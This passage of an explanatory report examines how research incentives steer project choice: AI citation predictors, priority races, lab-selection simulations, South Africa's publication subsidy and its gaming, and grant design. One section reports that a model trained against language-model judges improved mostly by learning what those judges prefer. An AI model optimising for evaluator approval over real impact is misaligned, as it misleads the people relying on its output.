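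Scores correlated with the rank of the journals that later published the preprints. The company then paired high-scoring preprints that ended up in low-ranking journals with low-scoring preprints that ended up in high-ranking ones, and asked experts which was better. The experts preferred the preprint with the higher QED Score 75% of the time. This suggests that the score is a better guide than journal rank when the two conflict, but the company ran the test itself, and one of the experts had a preprint in QED's top 1%. The experts were also judging finished work, so the test can't show whether the system could pick out good proposals. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist at ETH Zürich with no link to the company, thinks the score probably captures one dimension of quality and opposes using it to evaluate careers.

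### Fashionable topics

A system that predicts citations will tend to favour topics that many people are about to work on, because their papers will cite earlier work on those topics. These are also the topics where somebody else is most likely to do the same work soon, so a project with a high predicted citation count may have a low counterfactual impact.

The conflict is clearest in a system trained to write proposals from a research question and some earlier papers. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scored each proposal by its similarity to the closest match among papers from 2025, which were published after the system's training papers. Training raised the scores by up to about 11%. In comparisons, experts preferred the resulting proposals about as often as ones derived from real papers, so the method seems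 to produce sensible proposals.

A proposal gets a top score from Wang and colleagues' method if somebody else published nearly the same thing within about a year. An idea worth 100 units a year that a rival would have published one year later has a counterfactual impact of 100 units. An idea worth only 20 units a year that nobody else would have had for ten years has a counterfactual impact of 200, but it would get a low score because no paper from 2025 resembles it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not a complete measure of quality. It could still help a researcher predict what her rivals will do next.

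### Ideas that look good until someone tries them

Predictors that rate ideas by how promising they sound can also be wrong because an idea's ratings may fall once someone carries it out. In a 2024 study with more than 100 language-processing researchers, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 researchers, who ran the experiments and wrote short papers. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every criterion, including novelty and effectiveness, and the AI's lead disappeared.

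An evaluator who reads only the idea can therefore systematically overrate ideas from one source. This is a strong reason to train predictors on experimental results, as Wen and colleagues did, instead of on ratings. They tested their system on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas from Si's project. Each idea had taken a researcher about 100 hours to carry out. The system was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

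That is promising but far from conclusive. Each pair consisted of a new idea and the existing method it was meant to beat. If about two thirds of the new ideas failed, someone who always bet against the new idea would have scored just as well. All the ideas were about how to word instructions to language models, where an experiment takes weeks, and nobody has run a similar test in a field where experiments take years.

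### Rewarding authors for a predicted score

All these accuracy figures were measured on papers whose authors had no reason to write for a high score. If funders or universities used the scores, authors would have a reason to do so, and the scores would become less accurate (Goodhart's law).

Tong and colleagues have already run a version of this experiment with an AI as the author. They trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas that a version of Scientific Judge would choose. Three other language models then compared its ideas with those of the same model before training, and chose the new ones 81.5% of the time. When the team instead trained it using a judge that had never been trained on citations, the figure was still 73%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning to propose ideas that language models choose, and the citation data added less than 9 points.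 Nobody carried out the ideas, so there is no evidence that they would have had more impact.

Human authors could do something similar without changing their research. When Zhang and Evans replaced words in abstracts with synonyms, the perplexity score moved by less than half a standard deviation, which they take as a sign that perplexity measures meaning rather than wording. But a shift of half a standard deviation would lift a paper from the 50th percentile to the 69th, and an author could have software write twenty versions and submit the highest-scoring one.

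Authors could also change what they study. If a predictor favours broad methods over careful measurements of a single disease, a doctoral student who needs a high score has a reason to drop the measurements, even if they would have been more useful. And if people use the scores to decide what to read, high-scoring papers will get more citations because more people saw them. The predictor would then look more accurate without being any better at identifying good research.

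## How credit and careers steer the choice of project

Researchers had reasons to drop useful projects long before AI could score their papers. A project might bring little credit, take too long to help with the next job application, or be finished first by a rival. These pressures sometimes lead researchers to divide their effort sensibly, but sometimes to neglect important work.

### Dividing labour between methods

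Under the priority rule, credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, recall that Newton and Leibniz fought over credit for calculus, and that two governments had to settle a dispute between the scientists who claimed to have discovered HIV. The rule seems to reward impact poorly because it ignores how far behind the loser was. A team that publishes a week before its rival gets credit for the whole discovery, although its counterfactual impact is only the benefit of having the discovery a week earlier.

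The philosophers Philip Kitcher (1990) and Michael Strevens (2003) argued that competition for credit can be useful. If everyone picks the method most likely to solve a problem, too many people will work on the same method. Someone who wants credit has a reason to try a less promising one, because she will share the credit with fewer people if it works.

Suppose six researchers each choose one of two methods to solve a problem. If n people work on a method, it succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for method A and 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for method B, so each extra person adds half as much to the chance of success as the one before. The methods succeed or fail independently, and the people who worked on a successful method share one unit of credit equally.

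| People on A and B | Chance that at least one method succeeds | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0.788 | 0.131 | – |
| 5 and 1 | 0.809 | 0.155 | 0.150 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.806 | 0.188 | 0.113 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.779 | 0.233 | 0.088 |

If all six choose A, each expects 0.131 units of credit. One of them can expect 0.150 by switching to B, so somebody will. The split of five on A and one on B is then stable, because the person on B would drop to 0.131 by going back, and a second person leaving A would drop from 0.155 to 0.113. This split also gives the best chance of solving the problem, 0.81, compared with 0.79 when all six choose A.

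The example favors competition because it assumes that both methods earn full credit if both succeed. Under a strict priority rule, the slower method would earn nothing. If each method is equally likely to finish first when both succeed, a lone researcher on B can expect only 0.092, so all six stay on A. The argument therefore depends on how much credit goes to the method that finishes second.

In at least one field, researchers who lose a race still get most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races in structural biology and found that losing teams received 21% fewer citations. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2023) found that losing reduced the chance of publishing at all by only 2.6%. If a slower method earns 79% of full credit, a researcher who switches to B can expect 0.138, and the five-and-one split is stable again.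 But the losing teams in these races had almost finished. A researcher who is only halfway through when a rival publishes may give up and get nothing.

The model also leaves out most of what makes the choice difficult. Its six researchers know each method's chance of success and what the others are doing, whereas real researchers often know little about their rivals' work. The six can also use either method equally well, and they have already agreed on the problem. Competition may divide them sensibly between the two methods, but all six may ignore a different problem because solving it would bring less credit, even if it would help more people.

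### Thresholds for getting and keeping a job

A tenure committee decides on a fixed date, and a candidate who narrowly misses its standard loses her job, as does one who misses it by a lot. This affects how much risk she can take.

Suppose a safe project earns 1 unit of credit with a 90% chance, and a risky one earns 12 units with a 10% chance. The risky project earns more on average, 1.2 units compared with 0.9. But suppose a researcher has time for four projects and needs 3 units to keep her job. With four safe projects, she can fail at one and still reach 3 units, and her chance of keeping the job is 95%. With four risky ones, she needs at least one success, and her chance is 34%. Replacing even one of the safe projects with a risky one lowers her chance from 95% to 76%.

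A higher threshold favors risky projects. If she needs 5 units, four safe projects are never enough, but four risky ones give her a 34% chance. So a department discourages risk if it wants a steady record and encourages it if it hires only people with a spectacular result.

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often biomedical chemists take risks and what they gain by it. They used 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical research, and counted two chemicals as linked once the same article had mentioned both. Of the links in articles from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% repeated a known link, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were "jumps", which involved a chemical that had not appeared before.

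These shares hardly changed over the period, even though the number of possible new links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Many of the possible links are surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues infer that chemists were increasingly concentrating on what they already knew.

The riskier papers earned more citations. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.4 citations, papers with a new link 11.0, and papers with a new chemical 12.9. Whether the risk was worth taking depends on how many projects failed. If 90% of the repeat projects led to a paper, projects with a new chemical would need a success rate of at least 58% to earn as many citations on average, and projects with a new link would need 69%. Foster and colleagues think the true rates are lower, which would make the safe strategy better even on average. They couldn't check this because failed projects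 leave no papers.

If they are right, a chemist who simply wants the most citations would choose safe projects even with tenure. Thresholds may make young chemists even more cautious, but they aren't needed to explain why most of the field repeats known links. The extra reward for risk in these data is also far smaller than in the invented example, where a successful risky project earns 12 times as much as a safe one.

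Foster and colleagues suggest that some scientists take the risk as a gamble on extraordinary recognition. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals more often than other authors, and the most-cited articles did so more often than other articles. But prizes go to people whose gambles succeeded, and the data don't show how many others took the same risks and got nothing. The link counts are also rough, because an article that mentions ten chemicals adds 45 links, some of which have little to do with its main finding.

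Personality may matter as well as incentives. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,357 professors at about 150 American institutions. The strongest predictors of how risky professors believed their research to be included the share of their time they spent raising money, their willingness to take risks in their personal lives, and whether they aimed to generate or test hypotheses. These are correlations, and only about 3% of those invited completed the survey. Still, if people who like risk choose risky research, changing the tenure rules may have less effect than the example with four projects suggests.

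Funding can add to the pressure for safe work, since reviewers tend to give highly novel proposals lower scores.

### Races to publish first

After choosing a project, a researcher has to decide how long to spend on it. More time usually means better work, but it also gives a rival more time to publish first. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* starts from the idea that the most promising projects attract the most rivals. If so, scientists will rush the most important projects and produce lower-quality work on them than on others.

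To test this, Hill and Stein needed a field in which they could measure both the quality of the work and how promising it had looked beforehand. They chose structural biology, whose researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by firing X-rays at crystals. These researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected the data, when they submitted the structure and how well it fits the data. Hill and Stein combined three of the bank's measures into an index of quality. One of them, resolution, is the size of the smallest detail the experiment can detect, and researchers can't manipulate it.

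Hill and Stein measured a project's potential by predicting its citations from facts a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They used a statistical procedure to select the useful predictors from more than 4,000 candidates and predict how each paper would rank by citations in its first three years. The predictions explained about 18% of the variation in rank (a correlation of about 0.42). This is a rough measure, but they needed only a general tendency across thousands of projects.

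They then compared structures at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential. About 6% of the low-potential structures were in a race, meaning that a second team had already submitted the same structure when the first team's became public. The rate was about 60% higher for the high-potential structures. Scientists also finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

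Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, in case important proteins are harder to work with, and the gap in quality fell only to about 0.6 standard deviations. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap was still about 0.5, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

The best evidence that competition is responsible comes from scientists who had less reason to race. Government-funded structural genomics groups have the job of depositing a wide variety of structures, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If important proteins were just harder to work on, these groups should have had the same trouble with them, but potential and quality were less closely related in their work. In a survey experiment covering several fields, Hill and Stein also randomly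 varied how much competition researchers expected, and those who expected more said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams eventually recover most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually takes an entirely new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion allowing for uncertainty about the cost of each one.

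Whether racing is worth a less sharp picture of the structure depends on what people do with the two months it saves. Those months could easily be worth more than the sharper picture if a vaccine developer is waiting for the structure. If the next paper to use it won't appear for three years, they are worth almost nothing, but the priority rule still rewards the winner.

### How weak methods can spread without anyone cheating

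In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that research methods could get worse even if no researcher responded to incentives. Laboratories that publish more get more funding and place more of their students in jobs, and those students take their teachers' methods with them. If careless methods produce more papers, they will spread even if everyone who uses them is honest.

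Smaldino and McElreath simulate 100 labs. In each round:

1. Labs test new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. A lab that makes more effort to avoid errors tests fewer of them.
2. A lab publishes every positive result and earns credit for it. It can't publish negative results.
3. The oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. Of another ten, the lab with the most credit founds a new lab, which copies its methods with small random changes.

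Effort e runs from 1 to 100. A lab starts a new study in a given round with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). Its chance of detecting a true effect is W, and its chance of wrongly getting a positive result from a false hypothesis is

false positive rate = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e)

With W fixed at 0.8, these formulas give the following results for three levels of effort.

| Effort | False positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | True findings among them | Share of papers that are false |
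|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

In the simulations, labs started at an effort of 75. A lab that cut its effort to 15 published two and a half times as many papers, and nearly all of the extra ones were false. Effort fell over the generations until most published findings were false.

Replication slowed this decline but didn't stop it. In one version, other labs could repeat published studies, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained from publishing it. Effort still fell to its lowest level, even when half of all studies were replications. The penalty made careless labs worse off on average, but the few that were lucky enough to escape it had the most credit, so they founded the new labs.

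How much the model explains about real science depends on its assumptions. Competition over the number of papers seems to have increased. Evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2005 had 12.5 publications on average when hired, and those hired in 2013 had 22, according to figures cited by Smaldino and McElreath. But some of that increase may reflect longer lists of co-authors. The model also assumes that students copy their teachers' methods closely enough for selection to act on those methods, which is plausible, but Smaldino and McElreath don't measure it.

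Their main evidence is a set of 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Studies with few participants are cheap but have low power. In the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011, the average power to detect a small effect was only 24%, and it didn't improve despite decades of complaints. This shows that something keeps weak methods in use, but the model also predicts that methods get worse, and the reviews show no such decline. That fits the model only if methods had already reached the bottom by 1960.

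In replication projects, about half of the 103 social science findings that Gordon and colleagues pooled held up, well above the 12% that would be true at the model's lowest level of effort. Perhaps hiring committees consider quality more than the model allows, as Smaldino and McElreath say many do, or perhaps more hypotheses are true to begin with. If half of hypotheses were true instead of a tenth, only about 45% of the least careful lab's papers would be false. We can't tell from the replication rate whether researchers are fairly careful and test unlikely ideas or are careless and test likely ones.

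### When cautious science spreads

Cailin O'Connor adapted the simulation to find out whether selection also favours cautious topics. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019), a cautious lab succeeds 80% of the time and earns 1 unit of credit per success. Risky labs earn much more per success but succeed less often, and many never do. As before, the lab with the most credit in a random group founds the next lab.

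Selection favoured risk more than average payoffs would suggest. In one set of simulations, a successful risky project earned 10 units, but successes were so rare that risky labs at first averaged about 0.5 units per round, compared with 0.8 for cautious ones. Even so, risk-taking took over about as often as caution did. Most risky labs did badly, but the few that did well had more credit than any cautious lab and trained the next generation. Risk-taking spread more often when more labs competed for each opening. Stronger competition is like raising the threshold from 3 units to 5 in the example with four projects.

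Risk-taking spreads less easily if success is hard to pass on. A student of someone who catalogues newts can learn to do the same, but a student of Einstein can't count on having ideas as good as his. When O'Connor's model gave students of risky labs a random chance of success instead of their teacher's, cautious research became dominant much more often. Successful risk-takers still placed students, but those students did no better on average than other risk-takers.

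In the model, cautious work tends to prevail when risky work succeeds too rarely or earns too little credit, or when scientists can't teach others to succeed at it. Nobody knows how teachable such success is. Sinatra and colleagues found that some scientists' papers consistently attract more citations than others', so success isn't all luck, but an ability that lasts throughout one person's career may still be impossible to teach. O'Connor also points out that the model leaves out the pressure on young researchers to publish quickly. A student from a brilliant lab that does risky work may be unable to find a job before her own risky project succeeds.

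She presents the model as showing how science could become more conservative, without claiming that it has. The model is most useful as a warning to funders. Larger rewards may help risky work spread if the researchers who do it can train successors, but otherwise the work may end when those researchers stop doing it.

### The cost of moving researchers to a new topic

If rewards steer researchers away from a neglected problem, a funder can offer money for work on it. NIH does this by setting aside about $2–3 million for grants on a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) compared applicants with equally good proposals but different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject NIH had asked for. Both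 effects faded after four to five years.

*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that few scientists applied for grants far from their existing work. Their decisions to apply depended much more on how closely a call matched their earlier research than on how much money it offered. Being in the top 1% for similarity to the call affected the decision about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

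Myers used these decisions to estimate how much money would make up for a change of direction. A scientist would have to expect about $4 million to take on a project that differs by 30% from her past work. Changes of that size are common, but NIH's usual grants are all smaller than $4 million. The estimate relies on a model of why scientists apply, because no experiment offered them different sums to switch. If some didn't apply because they expected to lose to specialists, and the model didn't fully account for this, the true figure would be lower.

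Targeted grants can be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. According to *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), the extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for them. A funder who needs one answer about opioid treatment may not care what the winners study five years later, but one who wants to build a lasting field has a harder task. A Research on Research Institute study that followed scientists' publications before, during and after targeted grants raised doubts about whether the effects last (reported in Science|Business, *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*). Funding doctoral students may be cheaper because they have less training to abandon, but the field will then need jobs for them when they finish.

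Established scientists can also keep newcomers out of their field, even without trying. Azoulay reports in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that after a star scientist dies, outsiders publish more in the star's field, and their papers are disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The prospect of challenging a leading figure was apparently enough to deter them before, as stars don't seem to have blocked them by controlling money or journals. Larger grants might therefore not draw outsiders in.

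### Do AI tools narrow the choice of topics?

New tools can also steer researchers toward certain projects by making them much easier than others. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI methods among about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics.

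A likely reason is that AI methods work best where data is already plentiful. A biologist who can publish three papers from an existing database has little reason to spend years collecting measurements on a disease nobody has catalogued. But the advantage in papers and citations may be partly due to selection, because productive scientists at well-funded universities are probably quicker to adopt new tools. Selection could also explain the narrowing if the fields that adopted AI first were already concentrated on a few questions.

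Narrowing can help. If AI raised method A's maximum chance of success from 0.8 to 0.95 in the example with six researchers, all six would choose A, because a sixth person on A could expect 0.156 units of credit and a lone researcher on B only 0.150. The chance of solving the problem would rise to 0.94, which is higher than with any other division of the six. Narrowing does harm when the tools make a topic easier to publish on without making the results more useful, because researchers will still move to it.

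## What happened when the rewards were changed

Several governments and funders have changed what they reward, so we can study how strongly researchers respond. To judge the effect of a change, we need to know what earned money or credit before and after it, who could respond, what was measured, and what would have happened without the change.

Suppose a university starts paying a bonus for each paper, and its output rises from 100 papers a year to 180. If a similar university without a bonus went from 100 to 140 over the same years, the bonus probably accounts for 40 of the 80 extra papers. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. Some of those 40 may exist only because authors split their studies into several papers.

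### Payment per publication in South Africa

The South African government pays its 26 public universities for what their staff publish. Under a policy in effect since 2005, a journal article earns one unit, and a scholarly book can now earn up to ten. Muthama and McKenna (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of Using Direct Incentives to Drive the Complex Task*, put the value of a unit at R108,000 in 2017/18. A unit is now worth about R130,000, or several thousand US dollars.

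The universities compete for a shared budget, which also pays them for research master's and doctoral graduates. It was R5.8 billion in 2025/26. The more units they claim in total, the less each unit is worth in later years. Suppose two universities share R20 million and have 100 units each, so each gets R10 million. If one doubles its output, it gets R13.3 million. If both double their output, each still gets R10 million. A university may therefore have to publish more just to keep its income.

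Universities earned 7,230 units in 2005 and 25,982 in 2024, an increase of about 7% a year. Muthama and McKenna note that the number of academics grew by only 12% while units rose to 18,872 in 2017, so hiring explains little of the increase. But academics around the world were also publishing more. If South African output had grown by 4% a year without the policy, roughly as fast as the world's output of scientific papers for much of this period, it would have reached about 15,200 units by 2024, and the policy would account for 57% of the rise. If it had grown by 6% a year, as it might in a country catching up with richer ones, the policy's share would fall to 22%.

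Earlier data might have helped to choose between these rates, but the series starts in 2005, the policy's first year. The policy also revised an older one, so the change that year wasn't simply from no payment to payment.

Some of the growth came from changes in how publications were counted. The Department of Higher Education and Training's *Report on the Evaluation of the 2019 Universities' Research Output* (2021) links the growth after 2016 to the department's decision to accept more journals, mainly those in the Scopus database, and to give books more units. In 2019, 14.5% of the articles that universities claimed were in journals that only Scopus listed. If those articles earned a proportional share of the journal units, they brought in about 2,500 units, or half of the total rise since 2015. Under the old rules, some of them would presumably have been published in another accepted journal.

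Many universities passed part of the subsidy on to authors. The University of Venda put 15% of it into the author's salary and 35% into the author's research account. The University of Fort Hare paid R20,000 per unit, which authors could take as cash. Independent assessors found that Fort Hare had paid more than R86 million into academics' personal bank accounts since the start of 2014, and that 14 professors had each received more than R1 million. The department had warned universities in 2015 to be cautious about paying authors directly.

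Muthama and McKenna found that only the University of Cape Town and Rhodes University made no such payments. Output still rose at both, and in 2017 Rhodes had the most units per academic in the country, at 1.80. So personal bonuses aren't necessary for high output. They may still increase it, and ruling that out would require comparing how much output grew at universities with and without bonuses. Both universities also receive the subsidy and consider publications when they promote staff.

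### How people gamed the subsidy

The formula pays much more for some ways of publishing a study than for others. If the authors work at different universities, the universities share the subsidy. The table shows what one study would earn a university at R130,000 per unit, if authors share units equally.

| How the study is published | Units | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| One article by one author | 1 | R130,000 |
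| Three shorter articles by the same author | 3 | R390,000 |
| One article with nine co-authors at other institutions | 0.1 | R13,000 |

The payment doesn't depend on how good the accepted journal is. Lynn Morris, who is responsible for research at the University of the Witwatersrand, made this point to TimesLIVE, according to UA.News' *South Africa plans to limit number of publications eligible for subsidies*. A single-author paper in a minor local journal earns a full unit, while a large international study in a respected journal may earn a fraction of one. One academic told Muthama and McKenna, "What we care is whether that journal gets the university money."

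In *The unintended consequences of publication incentives*, Mouton and Van Niekerk attribute four problems to the policy. Academics published more in predatory journals, which charge authors and do little or no real peer review, and more in other low-quality journals. They formed publication cartels, and some papers listed universities where the authors didn't really work. A university can gain from this last practice by appointing a foreign researcher as a "visiting fellow" and claiming a share of his papers. South Africa then pays for research that he would have done anyway.

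Johann Mouton directs CREST, the research centre at Stellenbosch University that has studied the policy since it began. His team found one person who had claimed 125 articles and 30 conference presentations in a year, and another who had claimed seven books. At ten units each, seven books would earn a university R9.1 million. In 2020–25, 24 authors each claimed more than 40 publications a year, according to HeadTopics' *South Africa to cap academic research subsidy claims at three publication units*, a summary of reporting by Business Day. Academics at the University of Johannesburg claimed 26% of these authors' publications, although the university earned only 13.5% of the country's units in 2024, according to its *UJ extends four-year reign as South Africa's top research producer* (2026). Few people can do serious work on a paper every week, though high output does not prove that someone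 is gaming the policy.

These 24 authors can explain little of the national rise. They claimed 7,754 publications over six years, or about 1,300 a year, equal to about 5% of the 25,544 journal articles that universities claimed in 2019. People who game the system by publishing ten papers a year instead of five would be much harder to detect and could matter more.

### The limits proposed in 2026

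On 9 October 2026, the higher education minister, Buti Manamela, told universities that gaming had become so serious that the department had to intervene. McKenna, writing in Daily Maverick (2026), lists the measures the department proposed to introduce from May 2027. It would limit how many publications one author can claim, with different limits for different disciplines, and restrict claims for students' publications. Visiting fellows would have to write with a local co-author and declare all their affiliations. The department would refuse to pay for predatory journals, vanity presses, plagiarism, split studies and "gift" authorship, which credits someone who did little of the work. It would also blacklist repeat offenders.

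The blacklist matters because a university whose bad claim is refused otherwise loses only the money it hoped to gain. If the department caught one bad claim in ten, a university that submitted ten would still receive R1.17 million for the other nine. Submitting bad claims would therefore be profitable unless the penalty for the one caught exceeded that amount.

Universities claim funding each May for the previous year's publications, so the first round under these rules would cover work from 2026. Researchers had started or finished most of that work before they heard of the proposal. The rules could save money immediately, but any change in what people study would take longer.

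According to HeadTopics, the department told universities in November that it proposed a cap, from 2028, of three units a year for each academic's journal papers, plus one book. This would not affect most academics, since even Rhodes averaged only 1.80 units. CREST estimated that over 2020–25 such a cap would have reduced the University of Johannesburg's total by 14%, from 18,631 units to 16,069, and Walter Sisulu University's by 25%, from 2,659 to 2,002.

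Those estimates assume nobody responds to the cap. Suppose a professor writes nine articles alone in a year. She can claim three units, and her university loses the other six. But if she adds the names of two colleagues who published nothing, each of the three can claim three units, and the university keeps all nine. The cap therefore creates a new reason for gift authorship, which the department also wants to stop but will find hard to prove.

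### Australia and China

In the 1990s, Australia began distributing some of its university research money by publication counts, with little regard to quality. In *Explaining Australia's Increased Share of ISI Publications* (2003), Linda Butler found that the country's share of the world's papers rose afterwards, and that much of the increase was in journals that attract few citations. Over the same period, Australia's citation impact fell behind that of other countries. Her study became the standard example of how funding research by publication counts lowers its quality.

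Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström (2017) challenged this in *Perverse Effects of Output-based Research Funding?* They found that the number of Australian papers and their citation impact increased after the change. Other researchers, including Butler, disputed their analysis. It is hard to know when the effect should begin, because universities need time to respond to a formula and papers need time to appear. A country can also improve while falling behind others that improve faster.

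A lower average number of citations per paper wouldn't prove that the formula did harm. Suppose researchers write 100 papers that average 10 citations, and a bonus leads them to write 50 more that average 4. The average falls to 8, but total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,200. The bonus does harm if the 50 extra papers took time from better work, or if they cost more than they are worth.

Chinese universities paid authors directly for their papers, and paid much more for those in prestigious journals. *Publish or Impoverish* (Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu, 2017) collected bonus policies from 100 universities and found payments from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. The average payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was almost $44,000 in 2016. Tying bonuses to prestige avoids paying as much for a paper in a minor journal as for one in a leading journal, but a journal's reputation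 is a poor guide to an individual paper.

Large bonuses may also attract submissions that have little chance of being accepted. Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, compared countries' submissions to *Science* over a decade. Cash bonuses were associated with more submissions but not with more accepted papers. The extra submissions would waste reviewers' time as well as authors'.

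In February 2020, two Chinese ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and to rely less on publication counts. China's output continued to grow, but it is hard to infer the effect of the bonuses from this because many papers were already under way, universities could still reward publication through promotion, and in the same months the pandemic changed what researchers worked on.

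### Longer and freer grants

A funder can also change researchers' working conditions. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, chooses biomedical researchers and lets them decide what to study. In the 1990s it reviewed them every five years, and it kept paying those it dropped for a time while they wound down their work or found other support. NIH mostly funds specific projects, usually for shorter periods, and a scientist whose project fails may have trouble renewing the grant.

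In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the appointees, then compared how each group's output changed.

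The appointees published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. They were more likely to change the direction of their research.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso took the extra failures as a sign of greater risk-taking, because people who were simply rising stars should have had fewer. But if total output rose by 39% and failures by 35%, the share of papers that failed hardly changed. The share of papers in the top 1% rose by about 40%. The extra failures are therefore weak evidence that the appointees took more risks, and the change of direction is better evidence.

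The main doubt is about selection, because the institute picks people who it thinks are about to do exceptional work. Its advisers may know things that publication records don't show, so matching scientists on past publications can't remove this problem. For example, two scientists may have identical records, but one has an unpublished discovery. If the institute appoints her because of it, her later success will look like an effect of the funding.

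It is also hard to tell which feature of the funding helped because, as Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, the institute's grants were larger, longer and less restricted. Longer grants are usually larger. Among grants to large American research universities, one that lasts a year longer is worth about $500,000 more on average.

In an experiment within their survey of American professors, Myers and Tham described a hypothetical grant, randomly varied its size and length, and asked each professor how it would change her work. Her options included taking on riskier projects, working faster, moving away from her current subject and making her results more reliable.

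Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. This fits the earlier example of a researcher who needs a certain number of successes to keep her job, since a seven-year grant doesn't protect her if the university decides on her tenure in year six. Both longer and larger grants made professors less concerned with speed, which suggests that scientists race partly for money as well as to be first. Neither made them focus more on reliability.

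All these effects were small. Making a grant 15–30% longer or larger changed the chance that a professor chose a given strategy by one or two percentage points. The survey measured stated intentions, and few of the invited professors completed it, so the effect on real behaviour could differ. We can also learn little from the experiment about the full combination of money, freedom and security that the Howard Hughes institute offers.

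To find out how much professors value time, Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant is

value = A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

Here A is the amount of money, D is the number of years, and γ is between 0 and 1. They estimated γ at about 0.8, so 1% more money is worth nearly as much as 4% more time. For a grant of $1 million over five years, this means giving up about $45,000 to get a sixth year. The average professor in the survey would give up about $50,000.

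A funder could therefore extend its grants by a year and cut the amount by, say, 3% without making them less attractive to the average professor. But the people who value the extra time most would be more likely to apply. Myers and Tham think grant design may matter more by changing who applies than by changing how the winners behave. The change in who applies is then part of the reform's effect, as well as a problem for anyone studying the reform.

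### Promises to stop counting

Universities and funders can also try to stop rewarding the proxies. The best-known attempt is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which journal editors and publishers began drafting in 2012. Its signatories promise not to use journal measures such as the impact factor to judge individual papers or researchers, or to decide whom to hire, promote or fund.

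The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of a European agreement in 2022. Its members commit to judging research mainly by reading it, using numbers only to support that judgment, and to recognising work such as data, software, teaching and peer review. They agree to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index, and to keep university rankings out of the assessment of researchers. They must also publish a plan and report on their progress.

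Signing DORA doesn't show that a university's committees have changed their decisions. Erin McKiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in Academic Review, Promotion, and Tenure Evaluations*, examined documents from 129 North American universities several years after DORA began. Of the research-intensive universities, 40% had documents that mentioned the impact factor or something similar. Most of the universities that mentioned it supported its use. This shows that the practice survived, but not how common it would have been without DORA. A committee can also remove the impact factor from its rules and still give a paper extra weight because it appeared in *Nature*.

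A better test would compare how hiring changed at universities that signed with how it changed over the same years at similar universities that did not. Even then, a change in the rules might have little effect at first. Suppose a doctoral student expects to apply to 20 departments, and only five have stopped considering journal prestige. She still needs papers in prestigious journals for the other 15, so she has little reason to choose a different project, and the five departments will see applicants with much the same records as before. There is still no good evidence that signing either agreement has changed what people study.

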